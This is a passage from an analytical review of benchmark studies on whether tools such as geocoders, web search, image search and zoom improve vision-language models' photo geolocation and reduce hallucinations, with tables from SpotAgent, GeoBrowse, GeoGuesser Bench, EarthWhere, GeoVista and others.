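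Jia and colleagues don't explain the loss at long distances. The geocoder may be supplying precise coordinates for a wrong place name. That alone wouldn't move an answer across the 2,500 km line, since the coordinates a model remembers for the wrong town would be about as far from the truth as the geocoder's. The tool must also change which place the agent chooses, which it could do in at least two ways.

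A geocoder can introduce errors because place names are ambiguous. If a model recognises Central America in a photograph of San José, Costa Rica, and writes the coordinates from memory, it will probably give a point in the region. If it queries a geocoder for "San Jose", it may get the city in California, about 4,900 km away, and copy those coordinates into its answer. A geocoder also needs a specific name, which may push the model to pick one town when the photograph could fit several countries. Without the geocoder, the model can give a point somewhere among those countries, which may count as correct at the 2,500 km threshold. Once it has picked a town and received exact coordinates with a high confidence score, it has less reason to reconsider, even though the score measures only how well the name matched the map data.

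A system with a different design shows a similar but weaker pattern. In *GeoSearch*, Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao (2026) built software that follows a fixed sequence of steps. It finds similar pictures on the web, passes text from those pages to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and geocodes the location Gemini describes. They then removed the geocoder and had Gemini write the coordinates itself.

| GeoSearch on Im2GPS3k | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
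|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With geocoding | 23.56 | 55.06 | 67.10 | 79.81 | 89.59 |
| Without geocoding | 20.79 | 54.32 | 68.37 | 81.08 | 90.59 |

In GeoSearch, geocoding raises accuracy within 1 km by 2.77 points, which Le-Duc and colleagues attribute to less noise in the coordinates. It lowers accuracy by 1.0 to 1.3 points at thresholds of 200 km and above. Each of these losses could be due to chance, but they go in the same direction as SpotAgent's. They occur even though GeoSearch searches the web, so search doesn't always make up for the accuracy lost to geocoding. GeoSearch's search differs from SpotAgent's in that it starts from the photograph and runs before geocoding, whereas SpotAgent writes text queries and can search again after a geocoding result.

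SpotAgent's much larger loss may have another cause. It learned to use tools from runs in which all three were available. Jia and colleagues don't say whether they retrained it for each row of the ablation or only withdrew the missing tools during the test. If they only withdrew them, every row except the last shows the agent working in unfamiliar conditions, where it may try to search, fail, and fall back on the geocoder. Part of the third tool's apparent benefit would then come from testing the agent under the conditions it was trained in. The results at 2,500 km would fit this explanation, since zoom alone beats all three pairs of tools and only the full set beats zoom.

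The agent's behaviour with all three tools gives this some support. It called only the geocoder in 59% of runs, so it used search in at most 41%. Yet having search available raised accuracy within 2,500 km by 7.64 points across the whole test. If search improved only the runs that used it, it must have raised accuracy in those runs by at least 7.64 / 0.41, or almost 19 points. The agent may have saved its searches for photographs on which they help that much. If not, removing search must also have changed its answers on photographs for which it would not have searched.

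Jia and colleagues interpret the 59% as a sign of good judgement, with the agent turning to zoom and search only when the picture and its own knowledge are insufficient. They don't report how often the geocoder-only runs were right or whether a search would have corrected the wrong ones, and both are needed to test that interpretation.

### Photographs of shop signs

Many photographs in Im2GPS3k have no readable text, so Jia and colleagues also tested SpotAgent on pictures where a name is the main clue. They used Street View Text, a 2010 text-recognition dataset of storefronts and business signs from Google Street View. They ran the agent with its tools and again with the tools switched off, so both results come from the same trained model. The last row of the table below is a recalculation, explained after the table.

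| Street View Text | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 9.22 | 28.82 | 38.90 | 52.45 | 76.95 |
| With tools | 19.65 | 38.60 | 50.18 | 60.00 | 82.81 |
| With tools, if 62 missing photographs count as misses | 16.1 | 31.7 | 41.2 | 49.3 | 68.0 |

Accuracy within 1 km more than doubles with tools, from 9.22% to 19.65%, and rises at every other distance. This is the best evidence in the study that tools help, because reinforcement learning had also trained the model to work without them. The result is plausible, since a legible business name gives both the search engine and the geocoder something specific to look up. However, the setting may be unusually favourable. Google took the street pictures and also supplies the geocoder, and a shop on a street that Google has photographed may be more likely to appear on its map than the background of a holiday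 snapshot.

Jia and colleagues don't state how many photographs each row covers, but the percentages strongly suggest the counts. The figures without tools are exactly what 347 photographs would produce, with 32 located within 1 km. The figures with tools fit 285 photographs, with 56 located within 1 km. If these counts are right, 62 photographs are missing from the row with tools, perhaps because the agent ran out of calls or a tool returned an error.

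Runs that fail for such reasons may well involve harder photographs, so leaving them out could overstate the agent's accuracy. In the worst case, all 62 would have been wrong at every distance. Accuracy within 1 km would then be 16.1%, which is still well above 9.22%, and chance would not readily explain the difference. But at 750 km and 2,500 km, the agent would do worse with tools than without. The true accuracy probably lies between these extremes, so the gain at street level is fairly secure and the gain at continental level is uncertain.

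The test also doesn't measure each tool's effect separately. Some of the gain could come from reading the sign correctly after a zoom, some from finding the right business through search, and some from the geocoder's more precise coordinates.

### How far the model gets without tools

No such comparison exists for Im2GPS3k. The ablation in Jia and colleagues' February 2026 paper has no row without tools. A separate table tracks the model through training. Within 1 km, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL scores 3.97%, the model after imitation training scores 10.03%, and the model after reinforcement learning scores 14.12%. The first two were tested without tools, but the third model's scores match the full-toolset scores to the second decimal at all five distances. The rise from 10.03% to 14.12% therefore appears to combine the effects of reinforcement learning and of switching the tools on, and the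 table gives no way to separate them.

Other tests of similar models suggest how much training and prompting can do without tools. In *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built Geo-R, a system with no tools, by training the same 7-billion-parameter model to name the country, region and city before giving coordinates. They also prompted the untrained model to work from country to city. Jia and colleagues list the scores of several larger general-purpose models.

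| Model on Im2GPS3k | Tools | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | None | 3.97 | 25.48 | 43.65 | 64.29 | 77.90 |
| Same model, country-to-city prompt | None | 7.1 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 85.5 |
| SpotAgent before reinforcement learning | None | 10.03 | 33.67 | 50.62 | 66.88 | 80.77 |
| SpotAgent, final | All three | 14.12 | 40.36 | 57.80 | 73.43 | 85.75 |
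| Geo-R | None | 18.10 | 41.53 | 58.31 | 75.33 | 86.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | None | 10.94 | 36.40 | 54.29 | 73.34 | 86.42 |

Geo-R beats SpotAgent at all five distances, although only its 4-point lead at 1 km is clearly larger than chance. On YFCC4K, another set of Flickr photographs, it leads by 1 to 6 points at every distance. Jia and colleagues cite Geo-R but leave it out of the table where they present SpotAgent as the best system that doesn't retrieve similar images from a database. Geo-R's results show that training alone can take this model from about 4% to 18% within 1 km, past the 14% that SpotAgent reached with training and tools together. But Geo-R had more training, with 500,000 photographs in its first stage and 200,000 in its reinforcement learning, so its lead doesn't show that tools are useless.

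The two reward formulas also differ at long distances. SpotAgent's reward falls to zero at 200 km. Wu and colleagues used one that declines slowly across the whole globe, so an answer of Paris for a photograph of Lyon scores 0.74. Training with such a reward favors answers in the right country even when the model can't identify the city.

The effect of the prompt is perhaps the most surprising result in the table. When asked to work from country to city, the untrained model scores 73.4% within 750 km and 85.5% within 2,500 km, almost exactly matching SpotAgent. Within 1 km it scores 7.1%, about half of SpotAgent's score. These results call for some caution, because a 32-billion-parameter version of the model scored only 81.4% within 2,500 km with the same prompt, less than the smaller model. But prompts clearly matter a lot. Jia and colleagues note that an earlier study measured 8.58% within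 1 km for the same untrained model that scored 3.97% in their own test. That 4.6-point difference is larger than the one between SpotAgent's best and worst toolsets.

A newer and larger model can also make up for missing tools at long distances. Qwen3-VL-30B matches SpotAgent within 750 km and slightly beats it within 2,500 km, though SpotAgent leads by 3 to 4 points at the three shorter distances. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B has more than twice as many parameters but reaches only 78.88% within 2,500 km.

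These comparisons are all harder to interpret because the training photographs for SpotAgent and Geo-R come from Flickr, as do both test sets. Le-Duc and colleagues treat this overlap as a form of leakage when a system looks up similar images in a Flickr database. When they gave one such system, GeoRanker, a database of street-level pictures from another source, its accuracy within 1 km on Im2GPS3k fell from 18.79% to 10.08%. SpotAgent doesn't look up images in a database, but its training may have taught it which places Flickr users like to photograph. The test files usually have names containing Flickr user IDs, which a search engine could trace to the original page, so Jia and colleagues replaced the names with random strings.

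### Hallucination without a count

Jia and colleagues state that SpotAgent effectively mitigates hallucinations. They use "spatial hallucinations" to mean plausible but incorrect coordinates, and their distance scores are relevant to the claim in that narrow sense. With all three tools, 14% of the agent's answers on Im2GPS3k were more than 2,500 km from the true location, compared with 22% when it had only geocoding and zoom.

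The paper gives only examples of other kinds of false statements, such as a misread name or a feature that isn't in the picture. In some of the runs it shows, the model fails without tools and succeeds with them. In two others the full agent goes wrong, and one of these errors involves an invented match between the scenery and a map. The paper doesn't count such statements with and without tools, and neither the reward for reinforcement learning nor the filter for the 6,000 training runs took them into account.

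## The same models with and without tools on harder location tests

SpotAgent's results on Im2GPS3k don't compare the same model with and without tools. Several other studies do, mostly on street scenes without famous landmarks. In one test, adding nine tools raised almost every model's score, while in another, adding web search lowered the average score. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the tools that helped most with locating photographs in the first test were for looking at the picture, and the models in the second test already had such tools.

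### Nine tools on 300 questions

Geng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBrowse*, collected frames from public videos in which enthusiasts explain how they locate a scene. Level 1 of their test has 199 questions. In each, the model has to identify the country, state or city in a frame by combining clues, about three on average. In one example, the writing and the people suggest East or Southeast Asia, the date format and left-hand traffic point to Japan, and white licence plates confirm it.

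Level 2 has 101 questions that start from a photograph and continue along a chain of Wikipedia links. One question describes an emperor of the country in the picture who had a brain illness in childhood and whose son became its longest-reigning emperor. It then asks for the consumption tax rate in the year the son died. The answer, 3%, is the Japanese rate in 1989. It is a background claim, and the photograph only helps identify the country. Anyone who recognises the two emperors from the description doesn't need the photograph, so a better score on level 2 may reflect better research more than better vision.

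Each model answered the questions directly and then again with nine tools. Five of the tools crop the image, rotate it, enlarge details, draw guide lines, and measure colours and textures. The other four are text search, image search, a web page reader and a code interpreter. A language model marked the answers, and Geng and colleagues averaged the scores over three runs.

| Model | Level 1, direct | Level 1, nine tools | Level 2, direct | Level 2, nine tools |
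|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.7 | 48.2 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.2 | 42.2 | 25.7 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.6 | 39.7 | 17.8 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.1 | 35.7 | 14.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 31.8 | 11.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 28.6 | 11.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.1 | 19.6 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 13.1 | 13.1 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.5 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

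With tools, the six commercial models gained 7.6 to 12.5 percentage points on level 1 and 7.0 to 14.9 on level 2. The three open models at the bottom of the table gained less. The standard error of a single model's gain is up to about 5 points on level 1 and 6 on level 2, so even the larger gains are only about twice the standard error. But no model scored lower with tools, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

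The questions suit the tools to some degree, because experts kept a question only if they could reproduce the evidence for its answer with this set of tools. The same tools may not find such evidence for an ordinary holiday photograph.

Most of the improvement on level 1 came from naming the right country. GPT-5 got 60 of the 92 country questions right with tools and 35 without, but tools helped it get only one more state question right and no more city questions. Gemini 3 Pro improved on all three kinds, and its accuracy on cities rose from 13.5% to 24.0%. SpotAgent's geocoder, by contrast, helped most reliably within 1 km. GeoBrowse has no geocoder and grades answers by place name, so more precise coordinates can't raise a score and the gains have to come from recognising the place.

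Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. A second table lists Gemini 3 Pro's direct score on level 1 as 28.1% instead of 35.7%, which would make its gain 20 points instead of 12.5. The lower figure is also Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in the main table, so it may have come from the wrong row. GPT-5's direct score is 27.6% in one table and 26.6% in two others, and its results by question type add up to 26.6%. The main and second tables also differ on whether tools help the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its score rises from 7.5% to 9.5% in the main table but falls to 6.5% in the second, a drop of two questions out of 199.

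### Looking and searching

Geng and colleagues also gave GPT-5 one kind of tool at a time.

| Tools for GPT-5 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 17.8 |
| Text search and page reader | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| Image search and page reader | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| Image tools | 38.6 | 21.2 |
| Code interpreter | 23.1 | 18.6 |
| All nine tools | 39.7 | 30.7 |

On level 1, the image tools alone bring GPT-5 almost to the score it gets with all the tools, and the other four tools together add about two more correct answers. Text search alone adds about four correct answers to the score without tools. On level 2, by contrast, text search accounts for most of the gain.

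Existing agents built on GPT-4o show the same pattern. GPT-4o's direct answers scored 23.1% on level 1 and 11.9% on level 2. PyVision, which writes code to manipulate the image, gained more on level 1, scoring 29.6% and 13.9%. OmniSearch, which is built around search, gained more on level 2, scoring 24.6% and 18.8%.

The image search result needs some caution because the frames come from public videos that reveal the location, and a search engine might find the video itself. The model would then have looked up the answer instead of working it out, and it couldn't look up the answer for a new photograph this way.

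Looking helps more directly when it reveals something outside the original frame, since a second view may show a road sign behind the camera that no crop of the first view could. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, used 319 Google Street View images and let the model turn or tilt the camera between guesses. From the first guess to the fifth, the mean distance error fell by 30.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28.1% for GPT-4o, but by only 14.3% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Part of the improvement could come from reconsidering the same evidence rather than from the new views.

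### Searching within a step limit

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what web search adds for models that can already explore a stored copy of Street View by rotating the camera, zooming and moving to neighbouring panoramas. A model has 40 steps, each a single response that can include several tool calls. If it uses them all, it gets one last turn to answer.

The full test has 282 tasks, and the search comparison uses the 122 that ask for the coordinates of the starting point. Of these, 42 are rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship in 2023 and 2024. Mao and colleagues chose the other 80 themselves, leaving out places where the first view shows a famous landmark. An answer that is d kilometres from the true location scores

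S(d) = 5000 · exp(−10d / 14,917).

The score halves with every 1,034 km of error. Answering Paris for a scene in Lyon earns about 3,850 points. Giving no answer earns zero, about the same as guessing the other side of the world.

For the search comparison, Mao and colleagues gave 13 models a search engine and a page reader but left the limit at 40 steps.

| Model | Championship, no search | Championship, search | Other places, no search | Other places, search |
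|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,551 | 4,550 | 4,380 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 3,964 | 3,080 | 3,996 | 3,339 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 2,388 | 3,468 | 1,832 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 3,138 | 3,544 | 3,860 | 4,022 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,024 | 2,688 | 3,364 | 3,069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,649 | 3,206 | 2,884 | 2,767 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,222 | 2,444 | 2,467 | 2,662 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,016 | 3,999 | 2,717 | 3,979 |
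| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,698 | 0 | 2,184 | 125 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,668 | 238 | 2,100 | 507 |
| Grok 4.3 | 806 | 835 | 1,547 | 1,022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 119 | 1,125 | 312 |
| GPT-5.2 | 524 | 1,696 | 1,243 | 2,209 |

With search, seven of the 13 models scored higher on the championship rounds and four scored higher on the other places. The average score fell from 2,344 to 2,214 on the championship rounds and from 2,731 to 2,325 on the other places. Many of the changes are small compared with the standard errors, which reach about 250 points for a single score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gained about 200 points on one set and lost 170 on the other, so its results show no clear effect. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, which had often declined to answer without search, gained the most.

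Mao and colleagues attribute the largest losses to models that used up their steps searching, so these losses probably don't mean that web pages misled the models about the location. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 42 championship rounds with search, but without search it averaged 4,755 points on the championship rounds it answered, so it can locate places well when it stops in time to answer.

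Removing the tool for moving between panoramas raised the scores of 9 of the 13 models on the championship rounds and 10 on the other places. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose from 1,698 to 3,939 on the championship rounds. Allowing 80 steps instead of 40 also helped, raising GPT-5.5's score from 3,815 to 4,407. Mao and colleagues didn't test search with the 80-step limit, so we don't know how much of the loss from search the extra steps would recover.

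The instructions may also matter. Geng and colleagues told their models to answer within ten turns and give the most likely answer if the evidence was still incomplete. Mao and colleagues allowed "I do not know" as an answer, although their scoring rule rewards any guess.

These results are closer to GeoBrowse's single-tool results than they appear from the headline scores. On GeoBrowse's level 1, adding search and the remaining tools to the image tools raised GPT-5's score by only about a point. Mao and colleagues' models already had a camera they could turn and zoom, so search had little left to add, and it used up steps. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in any of these comparisons, and both have successors. A newer model that uses its steps more efficiently could avoid the large losses, but search would help it only if there were something useful to look up.

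### Whether there is anything to look up

*Where on Earth?* compares six commercial models with web search on and off. Its test, EarthWhere, uses two kinds of picture. The first part has 500 panoramas, and for each one the model must choose the right country from four options, which are usually neighbours. The test's developers removed easy scenes, such as those with national flags or distinctive writing on shops, which also removed much of what a model could type into a search engine.

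Search lowered accuracy on these panoramas by 1.72% on average and by 13.2% for GPT-4o. If the average counts each of the six models once, the other five improved by about half a point on average. In one case, GPT-4o identified the trees and fencing in the background and answered correctly without search, but missed them and chose the wrong country with search.

The second part has 310 pictures from videos about geolocation, many with enough detail to identify a street. Some questions ask for an address, and the score is the share of its levels, from country down to street, that the model gets right. With search, the average score rose from 72.2% to 76.9% on pictures from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, and from 21.4% to 22.8% on pictures from the Chinese site Bilibili, mostly of China. On each set, however, two of the six models did worse with search, and the YouTube result comes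 from only about 26 pictures.

On other questions, which ask for coordinates, the results for about 96 YouTube pictures resemble SpotAgent's results with a geocoder. All six models placed more pictures within 1 km when they could search, and the average share rose from 47% to 57%. Almost half of that rise came from o4-mini, which went from 27% to 53%. However, the average share placed within 200 km fell from 81% to 79%, and o3's share fell from 84% to 74%. On the 47 Bilibili pictures, no model placed more than three within 1 km, with or without search.

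The study also measured how well the models' reasoning used the picture. Annotators listed the visible clues that help locate each scene, and a language model checked which of them appeared in the reasoning, giving more weight to the clues that narrow the location most. On the YouTube address questions, the average clue-use score fell from about 0.65 without search to 0.58 with it, even though the answers improved. On the Bilibili questions, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Some of the drop could come from clues that were used but not reported, because GPT-5 shows only a summary of its reasoning and its score fell more than most. But GPT-4o's score fell almost as much on the YouTube questions. A model that finds an address online may have less reason to describe the picture, so its answer can become more accurate even as its reasoning cites less visible evidence.

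*LocationAgent* reports a much larger benefit from search on 300 photographs of China. The photographs come from a website where users post pictures for others to locate, with web search allowed. The researchers kept only those their annotators could locate, so nearly every picture should contain a clue that someone can follow up.

| LocationAgent | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Right city named |
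|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 54.33 | 82.00 | 100.00 | 84.67 |
| No text search | 36.33 | 76.17 | 100.00 | 75.33 |
| No image search | 21.33 | 43.67 | 99.00 | 49.67 |
| Underlying model alone | 2.00 | 47.67 | 64.33 | 58.00 |

Image search contributes most. It submits the picture, so the model doesn't have to describe an unusual roof or bridge. With text search alone, the agent is worse than the underlying model at naming cities but places ten times as many photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. Text search therefore seems to help when the picture contains a name and to mislead when the query is vague.

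The last row also removes the rest of the agent, including its planning and its databases of regional clues, so the difference between the first and last rows isn't due to search alone. Some of the figures also contradict each other. According to the paper, the agent named the right city for 84.67% of photographs, gave coordinates in the right city for all of them, and always gave a name that matched its coordinates. Another table lists its accuracy within 1 km as 52.33%. The benefit is probably large, but its exact size is uncertain.

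Jay and colleagues found the opposite for image search. They showed GPT-4o the top ten results from Google Lens, which searches the web for similar pictures, and asked for a second guess. The mean error rose from 793 to 1,470 km and the median from 197 to 368 km. The reported share of correct countries fell from 80% to 4%, which is difficult to reconcile with a median error of 368 km. The scoring may not have recognised how some answers named the country. The increase in distance error doesn't depend on country names, though. Jay and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results caused it.

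The pictures probably explain much of this difference. Jay and colleagues used Street View images from random points around cities, and a search for an ordinary road is likely to return similar roads elsewhere. The photographs for LocationAgent came from the internet, and many show a distinctive building or view. Image search was also the most useful tool for the agent in *REVERSE* on the Flickr photographs in Im2GPS3k. There too, the search engine may sometimes find the page where the photograph was published, which would make the tool look more useful than it is for unpublished photographs.

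### GPT-4o with different tools

Three of these studies test GPT-4o, so their tools can be compared while the model stays roughly the same. The model versions and instructions may differ between studies, so only the direction of each change is comparable.

| Task | Tools added to GPT-4o | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoBrowse level 1 | Image manipulation (PyVision) | 23.1% correct | 29.6% correct |
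| GeoBrowse level 1 | Search (OmniSearch) | 23.1% correct | 24.6% correct |
| GeoBrowse level 2 | Search (OmniSearch) | 11.9% correct | 18.8% correct |
| Street View images | Camera control | 861 km mean error | about 619 km |
| Street View images | Google Lens results | 793 km mean error | 1,470 km |
| EarthWhere, YouTube coordinates | Web search | 46.3% within 1 km | 47.4% within 1 km |
| EarthWhere, Bilibili addresses | Web search | 23.2% of levels right | 19.2% of levels right |

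Both tools for looking at the image helped GPT-4o. Search clearly helped only on level 2 of GeoBrowse, where the question itself supplies facts to search for. On the location questions, the effect of search ranged from a small gain to a large loss. The model was the same throughout, so model strength can't explain these differences. Better explanations are what the tool returned and whether the picture contained anything specific to search for.

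Search does help other models on location questions, as the EarthWhere results within 1 km show. But GPT-4o's results are a reason to assess each tool separately, because the average effect of camera control and image search could be near zero even if one helped a lot and the other did harm.

### Model strength and training

Model strength still matters when the tools and questions are the same. Geng and colleagues replaced the model's decisions with a fixed sequence of steps to find out how much choosing the steps contributes. Software cut each photograph into overlapping views, enlarged them and submitted seven of them to image search. It then searched for the titles of the top results and opened at most three pages. For level 2, it ran one more search on the question.

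| Model | Level 1, fixed sequence | Level 1, model chooses | Level 2, fixed sequence | Level 2, model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.8 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | 42.2 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 23.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.4 | 31.8 | 15.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 16.8 | 19.6 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.1 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |

For GPT-5, the fixed sequence produced 8.3 of the 13.1 points that tools added on level 1, and 6.0 of the 12.9 on level 2. So a good part of the benefit came from having more views and pages to read, even when the model didn't choose them. Letting the model choose mattered more on level 2, where each search depends on the previous result. The fixed sequence can't reword a query or drop a wrong lead.

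Geng and colleagues suggest that strong models filter out poor results while weak ones are misled by them. The drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on level 1 is too small to establish this, and the main table contradicts it. A case from *REVERSE* shows that a weak model can also fail by rejecting good results. An untrained Qwen3-VL-4B received search results that clearly identified a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. It rejected them in favor of its first impression, that the buildings looked more like Chicago, and then followed a second search to the wrong city.

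The same study tested this small model on all 2,997 photographs in Im2GPS3k, first without tools and then with zoom, text search and image search. With tools, accuracy within 25 km rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, but accuracy within 750 km fell from 62.6% to 60.9%. The model gave usable coordinates for only 71.3% of the photographs without tools and 83.0% with them, and the rest counted as wrong. Among the photographs it answered, accuracy fell from 45% to 43% within 25 km and from 88% to 73% within 750 km. These figures suggest that the overall score at 25 km rose because the model answered more often, not more accurately. They don't prove that tools made its answers worse, because it may have attempted harder photographs with tools.

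After training on 4 million geotagged photographs, the model scored 42.5% within 25 km without tools, more than the untrained model scored with tools. The finished agent, which was also trained on examples of tool use and then by reinforcement learning with tools, scored 48.3%. Compared with the model trained only on photographs, it gained 4.4 points within 1 km but scored about a point lower at 750 km and 2,500 km. As with SpotAgent and EarthWhere, the improvement was at short distances.

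Part of the training rewarded the agent for labelling its search results correctly. In a shorter training run, the agent reached 45.4% within 25 km with all the rewards for good tool use, and 42.2% with a reward for accuracy alone. This gap is probably larger than chance would produce. On YFCC4K, where more of the photographs show everyday scenes, the finished agent reached only 27.5% within 25 km. According to the paper, this is because image search returns little of use for such scenes.

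Wang and colleagues report the widest gap between models with identical tools. Their test, GeoBench, has 1,142 photographs, panoramas and satellite images. They gave the same zoom and search tools to five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Mini-o3 named the right city for 11.3% of the images, Thyme-RL, DeepEyes and the untrained Qwen2.5-VL each did so for between 30% and 33%, and the researchers' own model, GeoVista, did so for 72.7%.

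Mini-o3, Thyme-RL and DeepEyes had learned to manipulate images but not to search the web, and none of them named the right city more often than the untrained model. Mini-o3's median error was about 13,000 km, whereas a random guess would typically be off by about 10,000 km, perhaps because many of its runs ended without a usable address. Its 11.3% city accuracy may therefore reflect trouble with an unfamiliar format more than an inability to recognise cities.

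GeoVista is Qwen2.5-VL trained in two stages. The first stage trained it to imitate about 2,000 examples of reasoning with tool calls. The second used reinforcement learning on 12,000 images. Unlike SpotAgent, GeoVista had its tools switched on during reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for the right country, 2 for the right province or state, and 4 for the right city. Wang and colleagues tested what each part contributed.

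| Version | Median error (km) | Right city, panoramas | Right city, photographs | Right city, satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL | 2,209.82 | 24.22 | 44.73 | 16.10 |
| No imitation stage | 55.32 | 48.52 | 43.63 | 27.46 |
| No reinforcement learning | 11.17 | 54.88 | 57.23 | 29.66 |
| Reward for cities only | 4.11 | 75.00 | 68.95 | 40.68 |
| Full training | 2.35 | 79.49 | 72.27 | 44.92 |

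Each part of the training helped. Without the imitation stage, the trained model was no better than the untrained one on ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues write that performance collapses without this stage, but accuracy on panoramas was still double that of the untrained model. Reinforcement learning helped most with panoramas, adding almost 25 points to the accuracy from imitation alone. Accuracy on panoramas also kept rising as the number of training images grew from 1,500 to 12,000.

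Wang and colleagues credit GeoVista's results to its learned reasoning and its use of tools, especially web search. But every version in the table could search, so the test measures the effect of training, not of search. The training images also came from the same kinds of source as the test images, and the model may have learned what many cities look like, as Geo-R did without any tools. The abstract of a later version of the paper, for ICML 2026, introduces a revised training method called CasPO and reports fewer failed tool calls and more targeted searches, but gives no score with search switched off.

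## Experiments that count false statements about the picture

Distance scores don't count the false statements a model makes about a picture while working out where it was taken. Other tests count these statements, using pictures whose contents people have already listed. A zoom tool helps a model answer questions about small details if the model has learned to use it. But in the study that best separates the effect of training from the effect of the tool, training improved the models' answers more.

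### Yes-or-no questions and checked descriptions

POPE, a test from 2023, consists of questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture. In half the questions, the object is absent. The test picks the absent objects in three ways: at random, from objects that are common across the whole collection, or from objects that usually appear alongside what the picture shows. The last method, called adversarial, produces the hardest questions, such as one about a missing fork in a photograph of a plate and a knife.

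*Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports POPE results for Qwen2.5-VL, the model behind SpotAgent and GeoVista. On one set of photographs, the model answered 85.1% of the questions correctly when the absent objects were random, 80.9% when they were common, and 78.8% when they were adversarial. The drop suggests that the model partly bases its answers on which objects usually appear together. The paper also reports F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects the model finds. F1 can overstate how well a model performs. A model that always answers "yes" is right half the time, but its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 67%.

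HallusionBench, also from 2023, tests whether a model's answer depends on the picture at all. It pairs each question with an original image, such as a chart or a map, and an edited copy that changes the correct answer. A model that relies on parametric knowledge gives the same answer both times, so one is wrong. However, many of the images are charts and optical illusions, which have little in common with a street scene.

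Both tests ask about things the examiner chose. A person who asks for a description gets whatever the model chooses to mention, and CHAIR, a measure from 2018, scores those descriptions against a list of the objects in each picture:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = descriptions that mention an absent object / all descriptions

If a description mentions a plate, a knife, a cup and a fork, but the picture shows no fork, a quarter of the objects it mentions are hallucinated. Longer descriptions offer more chances for error. In Qin and colleagues' tests, 20.8% of Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions mentioned an absent object when limited to 64 tokens, and 35.5% did when limited to 512. A model can therefore improve its score by saying less. A later test, AMBER, also measures coverage, the share of the picture's listed objects that the description mentions.

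CHAIR looks only for objects on its list, so it misses a misread shop name, a wrong colour or a wrong count. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers mark every false phrase in models' answers and compared the totals with automatic scores. For three of the four models, CHAIRᵢ correlated negatively with the human counts. Li and colleagues' own measure, which also checks attributes and relations, had correlations of 0.22 to 0.33. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation between answers. Averages over hundreds of pictures may be more reliable than scores for single answers, but a difference of a point or two on any of these measures means little.

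Li and colleagues also found that single questions miss many errors. They had GPT-4o interview each model about a picture over several turns, playing a user with a purpose, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant. CHAIRᵢ was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than for brief captions. The models tended to build on their own earlier false claims, and they did worst when a question assumed something untrue, such as what the man is using to eat the cake when the picture contains no man. The interviewer asked some trick questions, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

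### The same model with and without zoom

Models trained with reinforcement learning to manipulate images, such as DeepEyes, Mini-o3 and Thyme, have shown sizeable gains on tests of fine visual detail. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports of these gains usually give the trained model's accuracy only with its tool available. The model may therefore have become better at zooming or better at answering from the first view.

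To separate them, Ma and colleagues trained two models with a zoom tool and tested each with and without the tool at 21 points during training. The questions came from six tests and were mostly about small details in high-resolution photographs. A wrong answer is a false claim about the picture, although these are not hallucination tests in POPE's sense.

| Average accuracy on six tests | No tool | Tool described but blocked | Zoom available |
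|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

These appear to be the scores before Ma and colleagues' training, because both models later passed 60% without a tool. Zoom raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 8.2 points and lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by 6.2. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-VL, but not Qwen2.5-VL, to use this tool. The middle column suggests that instructions describing the tool caused almost all of Qwen2.5-VL's loss, since its accuracy fell nearly as much when the tool couldn't run.

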